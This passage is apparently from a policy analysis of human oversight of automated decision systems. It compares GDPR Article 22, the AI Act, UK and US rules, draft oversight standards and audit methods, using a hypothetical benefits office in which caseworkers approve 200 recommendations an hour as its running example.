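Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit clearly has such an effect. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

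A public benefits office would normally need a law that authorises automated decisions. Article 40 of the Dutch law implementing the GDPR, for example, permits them where they are necessary to meet a legal obligation or carry out a task in the public interest, but not where they are based on profiling. It might therefore allow a program that only compares a stated income with a fixed limit, but it would not allow one that predicts whether a claimant is honest.

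Human involvement decides whether Article 22 applies, which gives organisations a reason to exaggerate it. In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities warned that an organisation cannot avoid the article by "fabricating" human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A caseworker who signs off a decision without seeing the income records fails this test, as does one who sees them but is not allowed to act on them.

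In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on a related case, in which a bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a score and that the bank took the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, SCHUFA could have refused to explain the score because it took no decision, and the bank could not have explained it because it did not know the method.

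Under the ruling, organisations cannot treat a decisive score as mere preparation just because someone else formally makes the decision. The ruling does not set a percentage of agreement at which reliance on the score becomes strong. As with VioGén, a high rate of agreement is not conclusive by itself. Evidence that reviewers examined the files and changed the outcome when the facts required it would be more persuasive.

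In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case about drivers whom Uber had removed from its platform for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic and that Uber had not shown otherwise. An organisation that relies on human review can therefore expect to have to prove that the review was more than symbolic.

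### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025, the Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR as part of a second Digital Omnibus, separate from the regulation that moved the AI Act's dates. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) argued that the proposal would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also let an organisation treat automation as necessary for a contract even when a person could make the same decision.

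National governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, resisted part of this. An early Council draft appeared to drop the change to the article's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's May version, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again described a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but it seems to have kept the looser reading of necessity for contracts. That reading would matter more to a lender than to a benefits office.

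The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations between the institutions cannot start until the European Parliament agrees its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing Article 22 remains the law.

### Meaningful involvement in the UK and the Netherlands

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has already replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

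The UK restricts significant automated decisions less than the EU does. An organisation may generally take them if it informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A British office could therefore automate simple income checks more easily than claims for disability support.

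The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, explained meaningful review in its guidance on AI and data protection before the Act changed the law. Under this guidance, reviewers should weigh and interpret a recommendation rather than routinely apply it, consider all available input data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to reject the recommendation. These requirements are close to the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out, but they leave out the reviewer's intentions.

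The Dutch data protection authority takes a more organisational view. Its guidance, published for consultation in March 2025, groups the conditions for meaningful intervention under people, technology and design, process, and governance. The authority warns that time pressure or an unclear interface can influence the reviewer's decision. The guidance interprets the GDPR and creates no separate duty, but it gives inspectors good reason to examine workloads and interfaces as well as job descriptions.

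### Two American approaches

California's privacy regulations define human involvement more precisely than the GDPR does. They took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use automated decision technology for significant decisions must comply with the rules on it by 1 January 2027. The rules apply when technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must:

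- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If a lender's reviewers fall short on any of these, the lender must give applicants notice before using the technology, explain its use on request and generally let them opt out. Instead of the opt-out, it can offer an appeal to a human reviewer who has the power to overturn the decision. The regulations cover businesses, not public bodies, so they would not apply to a county benefits office.

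US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. A use of AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as rights, safety or access to government services. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who operate them, provide suitable human oversight and offer a way to appeal. As in the AI Act, adding a reviewer does not remove these duties. For example, they still apply when a caseworker signs off on a decision if the AI's recommendation is the main basis for it. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, although senior officials can grant waivers.

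### The law and the checklist side by side

The EDPS wrote its checklist for EU institutions, whose own data protection regulation has a rule that parallels Article 22. The checklist does not try to determine where the law requires oversight. Comparing it with the legal texts shows which questions an assessor has to add.

| Legal element | Closest checklist items | What the checklist leaves out |
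|---|---|---|
| AI Act 14(4)(a): understand and monitor the system | Training on capabilities, limits and past failures | Whether the system lets overseers detect anomalies |
| 14(4)(b): awareness of automation bias | Bias training, tests of staff without the system | Nothing substantial |
| 14(4)(c): interpret output | Plain-language reasons, confidence scores | Whether staff interpret them correctly |
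| 14(4)(d): not use, disregard, override or reverse | Permission to override, accessible override buttons | Reversing a decision that has taken effect |
| 14(4)(e): intervene or stop | Authority to halt the whole system without reprisal | A safe state after the halt |
| 14(5): two people confirm a biometric match | Independent review of high-impact decisions, a tie-breaker | A ban on acting before two people confirm |
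| 26(2): competence, training, authority, support | Skills list, training, defined tasks, workload limits | Little, though the items set no minimum |
| 26(5): monitor, suspend, notify | Internal and external audits, root-cause analysis | Notice to the provider and authorities |
| 26(6): keep logs | Decision logs and audit trails | The six-month minimum |
| 26(11): inform people | None | Notice that a high-risk system is in use |
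| GDPR 22(1) and (2): limits on automated decisions | Authority and time to review | Whether an exception permits the decision |
| GDPR 22(3): human intervention and challenge | Accessible appeals | Whether a person decides the appeal |

The tie-breaker could cause problems if an organisation applied it to biometric matches without thinking. Suppose one guard confirms a match and another rejects it. If a senior manager settles the dispute by rank, the manager has not verified the match, so the organisation is not allowed to act on it. If the manager is competent, compares the images independently and confirms the match, two people have confirmed it, which arguably satisfies the rule.

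Most of the omissions concern duties to people outside the organisation. An office could satisfy every item on the checklist without telling claimants that it uses a high-risk system, or telling its supplier that the system may be dangerous. It could also have excellent reviewers for some claims while automating decisions on the rest without any legal basis. A manager who uses the checklist to prepare for an inspection needs to check these points separately.

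The checklist includes a maximum workload, breaks after demanding decisions, rotation between tasks and planted errors, none of which Article 14 or Article 26 mentions. A deployer could argue that it need not adopt any of them because it is free to organise its own work. That argument is strong for rotation, because an office might keep its staff alert in other ways. It is weaker for workload, because a person without time to read a claim hardly has the necessary support.

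The law does not require an office to test its caseworkers with planted errors, but an office that never tests them will have little evidence that they can detect wrong recommendations. Failing to meet a checklist item therefore does not prove a breach, though it may show an inspector where to look.

### Two hundred approvals an hour

Suppose a caseworker has full authority, can open every income record and approves 200 recommendations an hour. At that rate, she would finish the office's 1,000 daily claims in five hours, spending an average of 18 seconds on each. A proper check takes eight minutes, so she could properly check at most seven claims an hour, which would leave just over one second for each of the other 193.

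| Law or policy | Is her involvement meaningful? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | The Act has no such test, but her pace suggests that she lacks time or does not use it | Once Article 26 applies, the office may be in breach if it failed to give her the necessary support |
| GDPR, with the Dutch guidance | Almost certainly not for most claims | The office needs a law that authorises automated decisions and provides safeguards |
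| UK Act of 2025 | Almost certainly not for most claims | The office must provide the safeguards, and meet stricter conditions if it uses health data |
| California's regulations | No, if she does not analyse the other relevant information | A lender that worked this way would owe applicants notice, access and an opt-out or appeal |
| US federal memorandum | It sets no such threshold | The system remains high-impact, and the agency must show that its oversight is suitable |

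The answer under the AI Act depends on why she works so fast. If managers require 200 approvals an hour, they have denied her the time to oversee the system. If they allow eight minutes a claim and she hurries to earn a bonus, they can say that they assigned a competent, trained and authorised person. An inspector could reply that a bonus which penalises careful work undermines the support she should have, but the text is unclear on this point. The supplier might meet Article 14 in either case, because the screen gives her everything she needs.

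The caseworker's motives matter less under Article 22. If nobody read a claimant's file, the claimant received an automated decision, whether the caseworker was overworked, lazy or greedy. She signed all 200 decisions but checked only seven files, so only those seven claimants received human review. An office that reported "human review of all decisions" would be wrong about the other 193.

The speed of a review does not always show whether it was meaningful. If a claim depended only on whether an applicant had turned 67, a caseworker could compare the date of birth with the recommendation in a few seconds, and that might be meaningful review if she checked the original document and could change the result. The eight-minute figure matters because the office's claims require someone to compare several income records.

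The checklist would not reliably detect the problem, because an office could meet the requirement for a maximum workload per shift by setting the limit at 1,600 claims in eight hours. To assess whether the office had met its legal duties, an inspector would need to know how long the caseworker spent on each claim, which records she opened and which recommendations she departed from. If she never opened the income records, the office would find it very hard to show that she had considered all the relevant data.

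## How the frameworks compare with technical and audit standards

The AI Act requires that people be able to override a high-risk system, but it does not specify how the override should work or how quickly an overseer must be able to use it. Standards bodies are writing those details. Auditors have separate standards for gathering evidence about any kind of control, from a bank's payment limits to a caseworker's check on a recommendation. An assessor of the benefits office needs both, because the technical standards mostly concern the supplier's product and the audit standards do not define good oversight.

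### The draft European standard on human oversight

CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's recognised standards organisations, are preparing a standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, to support the AI Act. It is still a draft, which DIN published on 7 August 2026 for comment in Germany until 7 October. Older guides, such as *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) from the German technology association VDE, refer instead to EN 18229-1, which was meant to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together. By May 2026, the draft of Part 1 was titled "Logging", and oversight now has its own part.

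The standard is primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, according to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*. For the benefits system, that means the supplier, and it would mean the office only if the office had built the system itself.

DIN sells the text of the draft and publishes its table of contents. The headings show which subjects the draft covers, but not how demanding it is. The heading "Reaction timeframe", for example, gives no number of seconds or hours. An assessor can still use the headings to prepare questions for a supplier. The first group connects oversight with risk management, and the questions beside them here are illustrations, not requirements from the draft:

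| Heading in the draft | A question about the benefits system |
|---|---|
| Identification of risk scenarios | Did the supplier consider seasonal workers, whose income records can look contradictory? |
| Reaction timeframe | How long do staff have to restore a stopped benefit before the payment file goes to the bank? |
| Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention | If nobody can step in fast enough, what protects the claimant? |
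| Overload and conflict | What happens when 50 alerts arrive at once, or two overseers disagree? |
| Review of oversight assignments | When did anyone last check that the named overseers still do this work? |

The third heading suggests the drafters accept that real-time human intervention is sometimes impossible. Its wording is fairly narrow, and would hardly cover an office that merely finds it expensive to review every claim.

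The draft then divides oversight measures into three categories:

- Retrospective review: people examine what the system has already done, for instance by rechecking a sample of last week's decisions.
- Alert-triggered intervention: people act when something warns them, such as a conflict between two income records.
- Continuous monitoring: people follow the system while it operates.

None of these headings clearly describes what the caseworkers do now, which is approve each recommendation before it takes effect. The drafters may treat this approval as continuous monitoring, or they may agree with Baum and Laux that compulsory approval is not oversight in the proper sense. This matters to the supplier because the category presumably determines which requirements its screen must meet.

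Another group of headings covers the conditions for measures that the deployer carries out, the notifications that go with them, and limits on residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the provider has taken its own measures. Such a limit could prevent a supplier from selling a system with many known errors and relying on caseworkers to catch them.

Two headings cover automation bias, one on awareness and one on testing. A requirement to test would go further than the AI Act, which only requires that the system enable overseers to remain aware of the bias. But a supplier that tests before release will use different people, with different workloads, from the caseworkers in the office that uses the system. If the supplier's volunteers catch 80% of wrong recommendations in a quiet room, the office still does not know how many its own staff catch on a busy day, so it needs its own test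 with planted errors.

The draft has separate headings for the functions "disregard", "override", "reverse" and "safe state transition". An assessor can try each in a test version of the system, because a supplier may have built one and left out another.

The draft has a separate clause on remote biometric identification, with headings on technical means of preventing unreviewed matches and on reviewers' independence and competence. It ends with the instructions for use, the technical documentation, and an annex that matches its clauses to the AI Act.

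### What a presumption of conformity would add

As a draft, prEN 18229-3 has no special legal effect. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission described how a standard gains one. The Commission asks a standards organisation to develop the standard, reviews the result and, if it approves, publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Manufacturers that rely on the standard then count as complying with the corresponding law.

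EN 18286, a standard on quality management for providers of AI systems, was the first to complete this process for the AI Act. The draft for comment dates from October 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the finished standard in July, and the Commission cited it on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). Moving from draft to citation took about a year. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the oversight standard around August 2027, four months before the duties for most stand-alone high-risk systems begin. One example is a weak basis for a forecast, and many objections to the draft oversight standard could easily delay its citation by four months.

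If the Commission cites the standard, the supplier of the benefits system could more easily show that its design meets Article 14. An authority that disagreed would have to show what was wrong with the system despite the supplier following the standard. The presumption of conformity would apply only to the legal requirements the standard covers. It would not show that the office had given its caseworkers enough time, which is the office's own duty under Article 26, or that it had a legal basis under the GDPR for automated decisions.

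The presumption may also rest on the supplier's own judgement, because under the AI Act suppliers of benefits systems assess their own conformity without an outside body. A supplier could wrongly conclude that it had followed the standard, and the mistake might go unnoticed until an authority inspected the system or claimants complained.

Following the standard will remain voluntary. The draft of EN 18286 in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the ways a provider can meet each essential requirement of the Act, including human oversight: standards cited by the Commission, common specifications adopted by the Commission, other standards, or a technical solution of its own. Until the Commission cites a standard on oversight, the benefits office should ask its supplier which of the other options it has chosen and what evidence supports the choice.

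Because cited standards have legal consequences, it matters who writes them and how openly. In November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Controllability and the international draft

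The international standards organisations ISO and IEC are preparing their own guidance, ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). A 12-week ballot on the draft opened on 24 November 2025. ISO and IEC do not appear to have published a final version, and the British edition, BSI's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is still the November draft. The guidance offers recommendations, so an organisation could not fail it in the way it can fail a requirement.

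The draft extends ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification with the number TS 8200. Controllability concerns whether someone outside a system can observe its state and change it. TS 8200 supplies several terms that an assessor can apply to the override function in the benefits office:

- Control point: a part of the system's interface where someone can apply a control. The override button is one.
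- Controller: the authorised human or other external agent who applies it.
- Transfer of control: a change of controller. If a caseworker must pass a disputed claim to a supervisor, control moves from one to the other.
- Cost of control: the time, energy and other resources that the control uses, along with its effects on the surroundings. A 20-minute wait for consent is part of this cost.
- Safe state: a state that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or a loss of control.

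By the last definition, a halted benefits system that leaves claims unpaid is not in a safe state. TS 8200 also classes uncertain states as unsafe, so an office cannot call a halt safe if it does not know whether the system has already sent its payment file.

TS 8200 treats the effectiveness of control as testable. It has clauses on checking that controls function, on their other qualities, and on validating them in retrospect, with sample forms for recording the results. To test the override button, someone could change a recommendation, confirm that the new decision reaches the payment system, and measure how long that takes.

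Under the specification, the controller need not be a person, so an automated monitor that blocks suspicious decisions could qualify. Even when the controller is a person, the tests cover what the system lets that person do, not whether they notice errors. ISO/IEC 42105 deals specifically with human control, but it builds on this technical foundation. An assessor should not treat good controllability as proof that the controller has good judgement.

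### What a management-system certificate shows

A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs itself. The best known for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023). It applies to organisations that develop or use AI systems, so both the benefits office and its supplier could seek a certificate.

*ISO/IEC 42001*, Saxton's (2026) plain-language summary of the standard, divides it into 65 items. These include defining the scope of AI governance, making clear who has authority for what, assessing risks, giving reasons for the controls chosen, and having a process for impact assessment. The standard's annex lists 38 controls, none of which is titled "human oversight". The accompanying guidance mentions human reviewers with the authority to override a system as one way to pursue an organisation's goals for responsible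 use.

A certification body audits an organisation before granting a certificate, then usually checks it every year and repeats the full audit after three years. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for certification bodies, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* (2026). The auditors talk to staff and examine a sample of records. If the organisation never carried out the internal audits it had planned, or ignored a failure it knew about, they can require it to correct this before they grant the certificate.

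A certificate is therefore reasonable evidence that someone at the office is responsible for AI, that the office assesses risks, and that it has a routine for correcting faults, but it does not include a hit rate. The office might aim to have caseworkers review every recommendation, and measure this by counting signatures. A demanding auditor might question that measure, but the standard leaves the choice of goals largely to the organisation.

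The same standard would be much more useful if the office adopted the board's limit of 25 wrong decisions a day as its goal. The auditors would then have reason to ask how the office measured wrong decisions and what it did on a day when there were 40. Anyone who relies on a certificate should therefore ask to see the goals behind it and the list of controls the office chose or rejected. They should also ask to see its scope, because a certificate that covers only the office's chatbot is no evidence about the benefits system.

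Saxton's comparison with his own framework supports the same conclusion. He finds that an organisation at his level 3, where practices are documented and applied but not yet measured, directly meets 48 of the 65 items and partly meets the other 17. He drafted the comparison with AI assistance and reviewed it himself the next day, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. If they are roughly right, an organisation can satisfy most of ISO/IEC 42001 before it has measured whether its practices work.

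EN 18286 has a narrower purpose. It applies only to providers and defines quality as compliance with regulatory requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. The draft covers competence, responsibilities, changes to systems, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. It requires the provider to have a strategy for meeting the Act's human oversight requirement, but leaves its content to other standards or to the provider.

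Both standards belong to a tradition in which "effectiveness" means, in CEN's words, the "extent to which planned activities are realized and planned results are achieved". By that definition, an office that planned only to collect signatures, and collected them, was fully effective. Sterz and colleagues instead judge effectiveness by whether the overseer can reliably reduce risk. An assessor who reads in an audit report that oversight was effective should find out which meaning the auditor used.

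The two standards also differ in legal status. The Commission has cited EN 18286. CEN's *Information technology* (2026) made ISO/IEC 42001 a European standard too, but adoption by CEN alone does not create a presumption of conformity. A supplier that advertises a 42001 certificate as proof of compliance with the AI Act is therefore overstating what the certificate shows.

### The NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 of its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. Organisations use it voluntarily, and NIST does not certify them. The framework describes 72 desirable outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

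Several outcomes concern oversight directly. Under "govern", an organisation defines the roles of people who work with or oversee AI systems. Under "map", it defines, assesses and documents operators' proficiency and its processes for human oversight. Under "manage", it has mechanisms for switching off or replacing a system that performs in ways inconsistent with its intended use, and the people responsible understand their task. In the benefits office, an assessor could test the last outcome by asking three supervisors separately who may stop the system.

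NIST does not assume that every system needs oversight, and gives video compression as an example of a use that may not. An organisation can select the outcomes that matter to it and write a "profile" of where it stands and where it wants to be. This makes the framework easy to adapt, but two offices that both claim to follow it may have done very different things. One could put the hit rate of its caseworkers at the centre of its profile, for example, while the other leaves it out. Under the framework, organisations should measure risks and document how they did so, but they do not have to achieve a set result.

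### How auditors test a control

Financial auditors have long had to decide whether a manager who signed off an invoice had checked it. To do so, they test a control's design first and then its operation.

A control is well designed if it would achieve its purpose when competent people with the necessary authority carried it out as prescribed. It has operating effectiveness if people carried it out that way throughout the period under audit. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of listed companies, makes this distinction in its standard on internal control over financial reporting. The standard also ranks four kinds of test by the strength of the evidence they normally produce, from weakest to strongest: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control again. Inquiry alone is not enough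 to conclude that a control works.

In the benefits office, the override control is meant to prevent wrong recommendations from becoming decisions. In the office's original state, the control fails the design test because caseworkers cannot see the income records. The auditor can report this failure without examining any claims.

Suppose the office then gives caseworkers the income records, eight minutes a claim, and authority to override without consent. Under the new control, caseworkers open the records, compare them with the claimant's statement and override the recommendation if it is wrong. This design could work, so the auditor tests how the control operated over the next 60 working days, during which the office decided 60,000 claims.

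| Test | What the auditor does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks caseworkers what they do when two income figures differ | They may describe the rule instead of their habits |
| Observation | Watches caseworkers decide claims | They may take more care while someone is watching |
| Inspection | Reads logs of opened records, time spent and reasons for overrides | A caseworker may open a record without reading it |
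| Re-performance | Has a specialist decide claims again without seeing the first decision | A small sample contains few wrong recommendations |

The auditor selects 60 claims at random from the whole 60-day period, because caseworkers who were careful in the last week may have rushed through a backlog in the second week. According to the logs, nobody opened the income records in 18 of the 60 claims (30%). The 95% confidence interval for all claims is about 20% to 43%. The auditor can conclude that the control did not operate consistently, even if the system's recommendation was right in all 18 cases.

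This result depends on how the auditor defines the control. If the auditor had defined it as "a caseworker signs each decision", the same 60 claims would have shown no failures.

Re-performance is normally the strongest test, but here it needs a larger sample than auditors might expect. A specialist would need eight hours to decide the 60 claims again and would see only about three wrong recommendations, too few to estimate a hit rate. If the specialist found no wrong decisions among the 60, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all decisions were wrong. The system alone is wrong 5% of the time, so this result would barely distinguish the caseworkers' work from no oversight.

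The board's limit of 25 wrong decisions in 1,000 is a better standard. To be 95% confident that the office met it, the auditor would have to check 119 random claims and find no wrong decisions, which would take a specialist about 16 hours. But an office that made 20 wrong decisions a day, which is within the limit, would fail this test 91% of the time. A fairer test would allow some wrong decisions in a much larger sample. For most offices, it is probably cheaper to use the logs to check whether caseworkers make the comparison and planted errors to measure how well they make it.

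### Internal auditors and assurance reports

The Institute of Internal Auditors, an international professional body, first published its *Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework* in 2017 and updated it in 2024. The newer version is organised around governance, management and internal audit, following the three-lines model, and draws on the NIST framework. It helps internal auditors find out where an organisation uses AI, who is responsible and which controls exist.

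The framework is most useful at the start of an audit, because an auditor cannot test the override control in a system she does not know about. It guides auditors but does not set a minimum standard for overseers. The internal auditor at the benefits office would still have to define the override control herself.

People outside an organisation may want an independent conclusion about its human oversight of AI. ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements, sets out how practitioners should reach one. It covers subjects such as emissions figures and contract compliance, and it can cover human oversight if the practitioner can define what to measure and find enough evidence.

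The practitioner offers one of two levels of assurance. With reasonable assurance, which requires more work, she states an opinion, for instance that the control operated effectively in all material respects from January to March. With limited assurance, she states only that nothing came to her attention to suggest otherwise. A reader who overlooks the difference may take limited assurance as confirmation that the control worked, when the practitioner may have done little more than interview staff and compare some figures.

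ISAE 3000 requires "suitable" criteria, meaning relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable ones, but it does not define good oversight. This requirement protects against empty tests. If the office proposed to be judged on whether each decision is signed, the practitioner should object that signatures are not relevant to whether anyone corrects errors. She could accept the board's limit on wrong decisions, or the statement that a caseworker opened the income records for every claim. An oversight checklist can help her choose criteria, though she would have to add pass marks, which the EDPS checklist lacks.

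### The standards side by side

In this comparison, "checklist" means the EDPS checklist, and "assurance audit" means an ISAE 3000 engagement that tests a control.

| | Object | Assessor | Evidence | Outcome | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight checklist | The oversight measures around one system | The institution that uses the system | Ticks, with no proof specified | A list of gaps | None |
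| prEN 18229-3 | An AI system and the information its provider supplies | Usually the provider, with an outside body for some systems | Technical documentation, instructions for use and tests | Support for the provider's declaration that the system conforms | None as a draft; a presumption of conformity for the requirements it covers, once cited |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | A certification body | Documents, interviews and a sample of records | A certificate for a stated scope | No presumption under the AI Act |
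| NIST framework | An organisation's management of AI risks | The organisation itself | Whatever the organisation chooses to document | A profile of current and desired practice | None by itself |
| Assurance audit | A defined control or statement, often over a set period | An independent practitioner | Inquiry, observation, inspection and re-performance | A written conclusion with reasonable or limited assurance | None by itself, though a law or contract may require one |

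## Whether assessment can give false assurance

A favourable audit opinion or a high maturity level can persuade a board, a court or the public that a system is safe to use. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that laws requiring human oversight already provide this kind of comfort without good reason. Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court cases. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. The argument has three steps:

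- People mostly cannot do the oversight that these policies ask of them.
- Requiring it therefore makes flawed systems look acceptable, and shifts blame from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who operate it.
- Institutions should therefore have to justify using a system at all, and show that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it.

Green does not want governments to remove the overseers and let systems decide alone, or to give up algorithms altogether.

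The argument about laws also applies to assessments. If a claimants' group complains that the benefits system wrongly refuses families, the office can answer that caseworkers review every claim. Once an assessor has given that review a high grade, the office can add that an expert has approved it. If the caseworkers miss most errors, the grade makes a bad system harder to challenge.

### Inability or poor conditions

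Some overseers fail because they lack time, information or authority, as the clerks in Poland's job centres did. Green also describes failures among people who had more of all three. Judges in several parts of the United States could override the advice of risk-assessment tools. They often did so to detain defendants whose release the tools had recommended, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. More authority would not have corrected this. Experiments also show automation bias among experts who had the evidence in front of them, and Green cites research in which training reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

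Other evidence is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scores families for risk. People can also do better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing the system's suggestion. Green calls the possible benefit of such improvements an "open empirical question". *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds that human-in-the-loop arrangements involve many technical design decisions and often fail for reasons outside the person's control. The evidence therefore shows that people often oversee badly and that better conditions help to an unknown degree, but not that people are unable to oversee.

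Green has a further reason for doubt. Organisations usually adopt a system because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check it, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. This is a serious problem for anyone who checks claims one by one, but people who are worse than a system on average can still be better at part of the work. Suppose 100 of the benefits office's 1,000 daily claims come from seasonal workers:

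| | Seasonal claims (100) | Other claims (900) | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the system alone | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Wrong decisions by caseworkers alone | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Caseworkers decide seasonal claims, the system decides the rest | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The office avoids 20 wrong decisions a day without anyone spotting an error in a recommendation, though it would need a legal basis for automating the other 900 claims. Someone must still notice the pattern, which is systemic oversight. Green uses "human oversight" only for judgement made when an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, so the evidence barely covers people who study many decisions and change how the organisation uses the system.

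### Comfort and blame

Green's clearest example of false comfort is a 2016 case in Wisconsin. The state's Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The court knew of concerns about errors and bias, but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld the defendant Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. If a score is not allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it is allowed to, the court needed evidence that judges can tell good scores from bad ones.

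Police in Detroit wrongfully arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the technology and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, said that the investigation had failed, not the facial recognition. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible. The officers were what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, because they absorbed the blame for a decision to use a very inaccurate system.

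These cases show that people in authority use human oversight to defend a system, but it is harder to establish that they would have rejected the system without it. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, cites an experiment in which people initially trusted an AI system more when they heard that a human was in the loop. The experiment supports the claim that oversight gives people comfort, but not the further claim that this comfort leads governments to adopt more bad systems.

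### Whether hit rates answer the objection

Green argues that agencies should presume oversight is ineffective until they can show otherwise. An assessment that reports hit rates provides much of the evidence Green asks for. At the original benefits office, a hit rate of zero would have shown at once that oversight was ineffective.

A good hit rate can mislead because too many decisions may still be wrong after review. Team A in the benefits office, for example, caught 60% of errors but left 30 wrong decisions in 1,000, more than the 25 the board accepts. The assessor should therefore report how many decisions are still wrong after review, alongside the board's limit.

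Hit rates also don't measure whether a system's purpose is acceptable. Suppose the office used a system to select foreign-born claimants for fraud investigations. Caseworkers who corrected every mistake about where a claimant was born would have a hit rate of 100%, but the office would still be discriminating against foreign-born claimants. Green argues that effective oversight would make an unjust system harder to oppose, because its defenders could point to the quality control. An assessor can't resolve this objection by measuring overseers, and so has to ask whether the use is acceptable before testing how well people oversee it.

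### Institutionalised distrust

Laux agrees with Green that the problem calls for better institutions, and proposes designing them on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated. The idea comes from democratic theory. Elections, courts and the separation of powers all express distrust of officials, and the sociologist Piotr Sztompka argues that people can trust a democracy partly for that reason. Laux derives six principles from Sztompka's work, mainly for public bodies:

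| Principle | What it involves | A possible use in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | The institution gives reasons for using the system and tests its overseers' competence and incentives | It tests caseworkers with and without the bonus |
| Periodical mandates | Auditors rotate, so they depend less on pleasing one client | A different firm audits the office every three years |
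| Collective decisions | Several people decide, which limits the effect of one person's motives or errors | Three people decide disputed claims |
| Limited competence of institutions | Oversight bodies have limited powers and check one another | A second body can re-examine the auditor's sample |
| Justiciability and accountability | People can complain, appeal or go to court | A claimant can challenge a review that nobody carried out properly |
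| Transparency | The institution discloses how oversight works and how well | It publishes the time spent on each claim and the test results |

Several of these principles apply to assessors as well as caseworkers, which matters if a grade can itself give false comfort. An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, and rotating auditors weakens that reason.

Laux expects every principle that applies to an overseer to improve incentives, but is less sure about their effect on competence. New auditors may know less about the system than those they replace, and a group can amplify its members' errors instead of correcting them. Laux also doubts that two people are enough to benefit from pooling their judgement, and suggests adding a third. These expectations come from theory, not from a trial.

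Laux supports Green's demand for evidence where there are workable benchmarks. Avoiding deaths and injuries is an uncontroversial aim, but people disagree about what makes a decision fair. A report full of test results on fairness could therefore create an illusion of certainty. A report on hardship payments in the benefits office should state how often specialists disagree.

Laux also wants technical standards to require disclosure of how well overseers perform. This would make weak oversight visible, but someone would still have to act on it.

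### Fixing the system instead of correcting its outputs

The EDPS checklist warns against putting a system that needs frequent human intervention into production "until those risks have been properly mitigated". To meet this condition, the benefits office would have to change the system, for instance by correcting how it treats seasonal income. Counting its caseworkers as the mitigation would defeat the purpose of the rule, because the EDPS also says that oversight is no substitute for sound design.

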